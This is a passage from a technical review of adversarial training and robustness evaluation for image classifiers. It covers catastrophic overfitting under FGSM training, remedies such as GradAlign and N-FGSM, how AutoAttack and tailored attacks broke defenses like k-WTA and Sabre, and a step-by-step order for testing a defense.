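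*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the network forgetting almost all the features it had shared across several classes. But the reported measurements come from epoch 10, the best checkpoint, and a point after the collapse, so the forgetting could equally be a result of the collapse.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. Here the pattern would be the perturbation the training attack adds. Vivek and Babu report a result that fits this account and looks like label leaking. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network scored 98.5% on FGSM examples but only 94.0% on clean images.

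Pan proposes an explanation for why training doesn't repair the damage. He compared the network's weights with their exponential moving average, which after each batch keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the new weights. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss is nearly flat along this path, so its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the average.

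This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' point that a robust solution and a degenerate one can both have a low training loss, and it adds that no barrier separates them. It is less convincing about why the weights leave the robust region. Pan describes the drift as random noise along directions that barely change the loss, but he also says that the drift has a persistent bias under plain FGSM training, where he measured it. The average's robustness during the collapse is also less surprising than it sounds, because after 100 batches 95% of the average still consists of weights from before the collapse.

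### Remedies

*SORA* (2026) sorts the proposed remedies into randomisation, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises an unwanted property of the network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's regulariser, GradAlign, targets the misleading gradient by penalising low gradient alignment, which is the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. The penalty is 1 minus this cosine. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, but made training about three times as slow because it requires differentiating through a gradient.

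Vivek and Babu avoid this by comparing outputs instead of gradients. During FGSM training, they tracked the distance between the network's label scores on the FGSM and R+FGSM versions of the same image. It was small at first and grew when gradient masking set in, while under PGD training it stayed small throughout. One of their regularisers therefore penalises that distance:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(x^{i}_{\text{FGSM}},\, y^i\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\|\,z(x^{i}_{\text{FGSM}})-z(x^{i}_{\text{R+FGSM}})\,\big\|_2^2$$

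Here m is the number of images in the batch, z(x) is the list of label scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss curves near the image in a way that weakens FGSM, R+FGSM still reaches a point with different scores, and the penalty grows.

The penalty matters more than the additional training examples. On MNIST, training on both FGSM and R+FGSM examples without the penalty gave 33.4% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, while training on FGSM examples with the penalty gave 90.0%. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column uses MIM examples generated on an undefended VGG-11 network.

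| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Transferred MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| FGSM with the output penalty | 83.5% | 56.4% | 49.1% | 80.1% |
| PGD | 86.3% | 54.0% | 47.9% | 82.8% |

The penalised network does about as well as the PGD-trained one, but on 100 ImageNet classes it was 3.4 points behind under PGD and 6.6 points behind on clean images. Transferred MIM would have been a poor way to detect the collapse, because the FGSM-trained network still had 76.4% accuracy under it, within 7 points of the other two. A small gap between FGSM and R+FGSM also isn't independent evidence of robustness here, because training has minimised a closely related quantity.

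### Adding more noise

Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, use more randomness than Wong and colleagues do. They add uniform noise to the image and then take a full FGSM step without clipping, so a coordinate can move by up to 2ε during training. They also add a layer before the network that applies a learned amount of Gaussian noise to each input value.

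Schwinn and colleagues proposed the noise layer because networks trained with Wong and colleagues' method often resisted gradient attacks such as PGD but had no robustness against SPSA, which doesn't use gradients. If so, a good PGD result can be as misleading as a good FGSM result. The exact calculations on MNIST show that this can't be true of every such network, but the possibility is a reason to include an attack that doesn't use gradients. The noise layer stays active at test time, so they averaged gradients over several noise draws when they attacked it.

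A related method, N-FGSM, uses wider noise and also omits the clipping, but adds no noise layer. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods, including N-FGSM. Pan and Yao trained every method with the same network, schedule and data, using three random seeds, and tested with PGD, AutoAttack and a newer attack called CR. They used neither R+FGSM nor MIM. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, as means and standard deviations in per cent.

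| Training method | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5 ± 0.3 | 37.3 ± 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3 ± 5.3 | 43.1 ± 5.3 | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 53.1 ± 0.3 | 47.8 ± 0.4 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 52.9 ± 0.3 | 48.0 ± 0.6 | 94 min |
| ELLE | 47.2 ± 8.8 | 32.5 ± 25.3 | 49 min |
| NuAT | 54.6 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.2 | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.2 ± 0.2 | 50.5 ± 0.2 | 117 min |

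Plain FGSM training doesn't score zero here because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which works like early stopping. Results from random-start training still depend heavily on the seed. N-FGSM uses the same compute, gives much steadier results, and matches GradAlign in a third of the time. NuAT, which penalises differences between a batch's clean and attacked outputs, nearly matches PGD training on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored 14.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

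ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, has the most worrying result in the table. Its accuracy is 15 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap for the other methods is 4 to 5 points. The means and standard deviations are consistent with two runs that trained normally and one that kept about 37% accuracy under PGD but only about 3% under AutoAttack. If so, even 50 steps of PGD failed to reveal that the third run had collapsed.

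Pan's remedy, from his later paper, is to reset the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. His training attack combines R+FGSM's random corner at ε/2 with a full step of ε, which was the weakest combination in Wong and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs make it far stronger. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, matching PGD training.

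The evidence for the reset itself is thin, because only one of those four runs triggered it. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came an epoch later in the same run, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the weights. It also depends on using PGD to detect the collapse, which can fail. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high validation accuracy under ten steps of PGD after it had lost its robustness on the test set.

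## Are FGSM, R+FGSM, momentum and PGD together a sufficient test?

Running all four attacks provides much less than four independent pieces of evidence. As white-box attacks, they all depend on the gradient of the defended network's loss, nearly always the cross-entropy, so a wrong gradient makes all four unreliable.

If a coding error reverses the sign of every gradient, FGSM, R+FGSM, MIM and PGD all lower the loss instead of raising it. R+FGSM's random step doesn't help, because the gradient after it is also reversed. MIM adds up reversed gradients, and each PGD restart lowers the loss from a new starting point. Accuracy stays high under all four attacks, so their agreement can be falsely reassuring. One version of Sabre, a defense from 2024, had this error.

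Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer a short table of different attacks, each tuned to the defense, to a massive table of nearly identical ones such as I-FGSM and PGD. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) add MIM to that pair. They call the three attacks extremely similar and expect that if one fails, the others probably will too.

### Which images does each attack break?

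Similar attacks can break different images. On the invented one-pixel losses, momentum solved loss B but not A, while the random step could solve A but not B. An attack's average accuracy doesn't show which images it breaks. If one attack breaks images 1 to 5 of ten and another breaks images 4 to 8, accuracy is 50% under each attack. Together they break eight images, so accuracy against both is 20%.

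To get the combined figure, the tester has to record the outcome of every attack on every image. Let c(a, i) be 1 if the network still labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n images,

$$\text{true worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_a c(a,i) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c(a,i)$$

The middle term is the combined figure, and the last term is the lowest row in an ordinary results table. If two rows are both 50%, the combined figure can be anywhere from 0%, if the attacks break different images, to 50%, if they break the same ones.

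Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined figure. They still recommend counting image by image, partly because it prevents papers from claiming that one defense is better against attack X and another against attack Y, a claim that doesn't show which defense is more robust.

The same records show how many images an extra attack broke that the earlier ones hadn't. A tester can also save computation by running each later attack only on the images that have survived the earlier ones, which doesn't change the combined figure. But counting can't correct a fault that all the attacks share, because the same images then survive every attack.

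### Thirteen defenses and their first tests

Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defenses from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Most of the original papers had tried an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense. Such tests were almost unknown in 2017, but by 2020 nearly every new defense paper included one. But many papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

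One of the thirteen, ensemble diversity, combines several networks and trains them to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong labels, so that one change is less likely to fool them all. Its designers had tested it with I-FGSM, PGD and MIM, among other attacks. All three took ten steps of ε/10. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the paper reported 48.4% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues lowered it in stages:

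| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from an image far from the original that the network already misclassifies, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. Changing PGD's settings caused most of the drop in accuracy, and this attack removed the last few points. The three sign-based attacks could each move a coordinate by only ε in total, a shared weakness unrelated to gradient masking.

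This limit affects PGD most. On a linear loss, ten steps of ε/10 take every coordinate to the edge of the box if the attack starts at the original image. With a random start, half the coordinates begin on the wrong side of their original value and end, on average, only halfway from that value to the edge. That may explain why I-FGSM tended to beat PGD in the original results, which Tramèr and colleagues found odd and took as a sign that the attacks had not converged.

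The defense with the jagged loss, k-WTA (k-winners-take-all), was also among the thirteen. It is designed to make gradients useless. Each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive. The loss stays nearly flat, jumps, and stays flat again, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range, so the gradient describes only the current plateau. The original evaluation used 20 to 40 steps without restarts and included transfer attacks, but no gradient-free ones. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 50.0% for an adversarially trained version.

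Tramèr and colleagues first attacked the adversarially trained k-WTA network with 400 steps of PGD. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. That takes two million gradients per image, while ten-step MIM combines only ten. For the k-WTA network without adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%. They conclude that k-WTA made adversarial training worse, since an adversarially trained network without k-WTA keeps much of its accuracy.

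EMPIR, another ensemble, takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. In the original test, its accuracy was 13.5% under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of the average. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, less than a third of the original ε.

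### When the loss is the problem

An attack can also maximize the wrong loss. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. If a loss isn't consistent, even an attack that fully maximizes it may end at an image that the network labels correctly. The loss they used against EMPIR isn't consistent, because EMPIR takes a vote among three networks and an attack only needs to fool two of them, but it worked well enough.

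One defense trains a network to place each class's features near a fixed point, then picks the label whose point is nearest. PGD had difficulty attacking it with the cross-entropy loss. The network's highest label score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the wrong labels' probabilities were around e⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small for a 32-bit number to store. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031 when the attack instead moved the features straight towards another class's point. FGSM, R+FGSM and MIM would all have had the same difficulty with cross-entropy as PGD.

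Averaging the results of failed attacks doesn't make them effective either. Mixup inference is a defense that blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores. It kept about 57% accuracy when its designers attacked it by averaging several PGD examples for each image. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran one PGD attack through the entire blending procedure, so that each gradient accounted for several blends. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% reported for the same network without the defense.

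### AutoAttack

AutoAttack adds variety to the standard test without requiring the tester to tune anything. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD with the cross-entropy runs for 100 steps and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with the DLR loss aims at nine wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps for each. It can succeed where the cross-entropy gives no usable gradient.
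- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also for nine labels. It uses gradients of the label scores but doesn't try to maximise a loss inside the box.
- Square Attack is a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs only the label scores, so useless gradients don't affect it.

APGD first proposes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

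$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big)$$

APGD also uses momentum, but a past move loses influence much faster than in MIM. Each step carries over a quarter of the last move, so a move's influence falls to a sixteenth after two steps.

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the box. In a 100-step run, APGD checks the progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if η wasn't halved at the last check and the highest loss found hasn't risen since. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. The long early steps explore the box, and the shorter later ones refine the best point.

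APGD succeeds on both of the invented one-pixel losses when it starts from the original pixel value. On loss A it goes from 0 to −1, finds a rising slope there, and continues to 0.25 and then 1. On loss B its first step takes it to 1. Momentum doesn't help, since without it APGD would go straight from −1 to 1 on loss A. APGD succeeds because its first steps are long. With one pixel, a step of 2ε tries the ends of the box, but a box with thousands of coordinates has far too many corners to try.

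The DLR loss compares differences between label scores:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the true label's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 12, 7 and 2, with the true label first, the loss is −5/10 = −0.5. If the network multiplied all its scores by 100, its labels and the DLR loss would stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy would vanish. AutoAttack's targeted version replaces the runner-up's score with the score of the chosen wrong label and changes the denominator slightly.

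Changing the loss mattered more than changing the search. The AutoAttack experiments compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, using the same number of steps. Only three of the six used momentum, which was the same as APGD's. The version with momentum and a step of ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy of the six, which is some evidence that momentum helps white-box attacks. The next table gives the models' average accuracy under that version. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the DLR loss without the denominator.

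| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average accuracy by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing the fixed-step attack with APGD lowered it by 0.8 to 1.9 points. A tester who has already run PGD on the cross-entropy loss would therefore usually gain more from running it again on another loss than from running MIM.

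### What the four parts found

In the 2020 re-evaluation, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD test with 180 restarts, which required much more computation. AutoAttack also found lower accuracies for all nine randomised models, with APGD averaging 20 gradients at each step.

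None of AutoAttack's four attacks was enough on its own. Compared with the best of the four on the same model, the cross-entropy version of APGD was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The DLR version of APGD was the most dependable, always within 12 points of the best. The next table shows five of the models. The cross-entropy gradient of Atzmon and colleagues' network was zero in almost every coordinate until the testers rescaled the network's scores.

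| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% | 46.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
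| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the first two networks, the gradient attacks beat Square Attack, as they should when gradients are usable. Schwinn and colleagues had found that networks trained like Wong and colleagues' often resist PGD but not gradient-free attacks. The result for Wong and colleagues' network is useful because it doesn't show this pattern.

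Square Attack reduced accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network further than either version of APGD, and it gave the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST models in the study. So 100-step gradient searches can miss adversarial examples even on a network whose gradients researchers generally trust. This doesn't contradict Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

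On most of these models, the best single attack lowered accuracy to within half a percentage point of what all four attacks left together. Combining the attacks helped more on k-WTA and on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. That network kept 29.1% accuracy against FAB and 29.7% against the DLR version of APGD, but only 26.9% against all four together, so the two best attacks had missed different images.

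The k-WTA row also shows the limit of a fixed set of attacks. AutoAttack exposed most of the weakness, mainly through Square Attack, but still left 18.5% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack left 0.16%. The two tests may have used different trained copies of the model, though that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. AutoAttack's designers propose it as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim it is the ultimate attack.

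### Sabre

Sabre processes an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The Sabre paper appeared in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, and claimed that the defense was three times as robust as the best earlier ones. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found warning signs in the published results. Accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.6% without an attack, 91.2% under FGSM and 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. The Sabre paper also reported about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn any image grey.

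The cause was a piece of evaluation code meant for defenses without usable derivatives. During backpropagation, it treated the processing step as if it left the image unchanged. Sabre's processing already had a usable derivative, so the code replaced good gradients with bad ones. Its developers changed the defense after each of Carlini's first three attacks, and he broke all four versions:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
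|---|---|---|---|
| First | approximation replaced a usable derivative | removed the approximation | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | rounding function sloped the wrong way almost everywhere | approximated its derivative | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third | rounding gave a derivative of zero | ignored the rounding while computing the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
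| Fourth | following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | reversed the direction of the steps | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

Carlini trained the second version's CIFAR-10 network himself because the developers had not yet released one. On MNIST, that version rounded every pixel to black or white, which limits what an attacker can change. In an earlier study, 13% of attacks succeeded against this rounding alone, so the rounding worked better without Sabre than with it.

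Each of his attacks changed one line of code and needed no new algorithm. R+FGSM or MIM would have used the same faulty gradients as PGD, so adding them to the original evaluation would have added nothing useful. Comparing FGSM with PGD did show that something was wrong, although neither attack could measure how robust the defense was.

The paper also said that Sabre was nearly as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. Sabre's developers told Carlini that by "adaptive attacks" they meant AutoAttack. He objects that no attack is adaptive in isolation, because the word describes how an attacker responds to a particular defense, whereas AutoAttack runs the same way against every model.

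### Testing practice since 2024

Many papers choose their models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 29 of its top-ranked models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They say AutoAttack often takes longer than training the model, so they looked for one strong attack to replace it. Their Probability Margin Attack is a form of PGD that increases the probability of the most likely wrong label minus that of the true label. It starts at a random point, and its step size shrinks from 2ε towards zero in each of two stages.

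Xie and colleagues report that this attack consistently beat other individual attacks on these models. It adjusts its step size but uses no momentum, which is consistent with AttackBench's rankings.

AutoAttack was still in use in 2026. Pan and Yao used it to compare fast training methods. Outside robustness research, *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) used it to test whether protecting the faces in a training set makes a classifier easier to fool, and reported worst-case accuracy across its four attacks.

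When Torp and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the usual budget of ε = 0.031, their models' accuracy fell to about zero. They could not compare the models at that budget, so they repeated the test at much smaller ones. At ε = 0.0005, an unprotected face classifier kept 89.9% accuracy, while one with a privacy defense called TL-DMI fell to 0.0%. More attacks at the original budget could not have revealed this difference, because both models' accuracy was already about zero.

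A language model can also help check a results table. Carlini gave GPT-4 his earlier checklist and images from the Sabre paper, and asked what looked suspicious. It identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack, and he confirmed both. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own tuning. Carlini's exercise doesn't settle whether they can, since spotting an impossible number is much easier than writing the attack that corrects it.

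### An order for the tests

A tester can start with checks that take seconds and leave the most demanding work for the images that survive:

1. Fix the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the test images, and measure clean accuracy. Run the attack code on an undefended network and on a published PGD-trained one, and compare the results with known figures. The Sabre paper gave PGD training about 30% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where other researchers get around 90%, so this check would have revealed a mistake.
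2. Run FGSM with several step lengths and R+FGSM with a single draw. R+FGSM is most useful here, as a cheap warning of sharp curvature near the data, particularly after single-step training. It tells the tester little if the defense was trained on R+FGSM examples, and a small gap never justifies skipping the next step.
3. Run PGD with at least ten random starts, try several step sizes, and keep every success along the way. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
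4. Run AutoAttack on the survivors. This takes up to 1,900 iterations of its three gradient-based attacks and 5,000 queries per image. If that is too slow, run PGD with a second loss and then a gradient-free attack. Include an attack that sees only the final label if the defense hides or distorts its scores, but allow for 100,000 queries or more.
5. Try white-box MIM on whatever is left, with several values of μ and steps longer than ε/T. If it breaks new images, count them. If it doesn't, a sentence in the paper is enough.
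6. Use MIM for a transfer attack, which is its strongest claim to a place in the test. Good surrogates include the same network without the defense, a PGD-trained network, and several networks attacked together. If computing time allows, add a newer attack such as GRA. But Tramèr and colleagues warn that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less.
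7. Write an attack for this defense. Begin with gradient descent through the complete system, and look for the component that makes it fail. Approximate missing derivatives, average unstable gradients, and replace a loss that doesn't track success. Do this even if every earlier attack failed, because those attacks may all have failed for the same reason.
8. Combine the successes image by image and report the resulting accuracy, along with each attack's settings. Release the code and the trained network so that other researchers can try to lower the figure.
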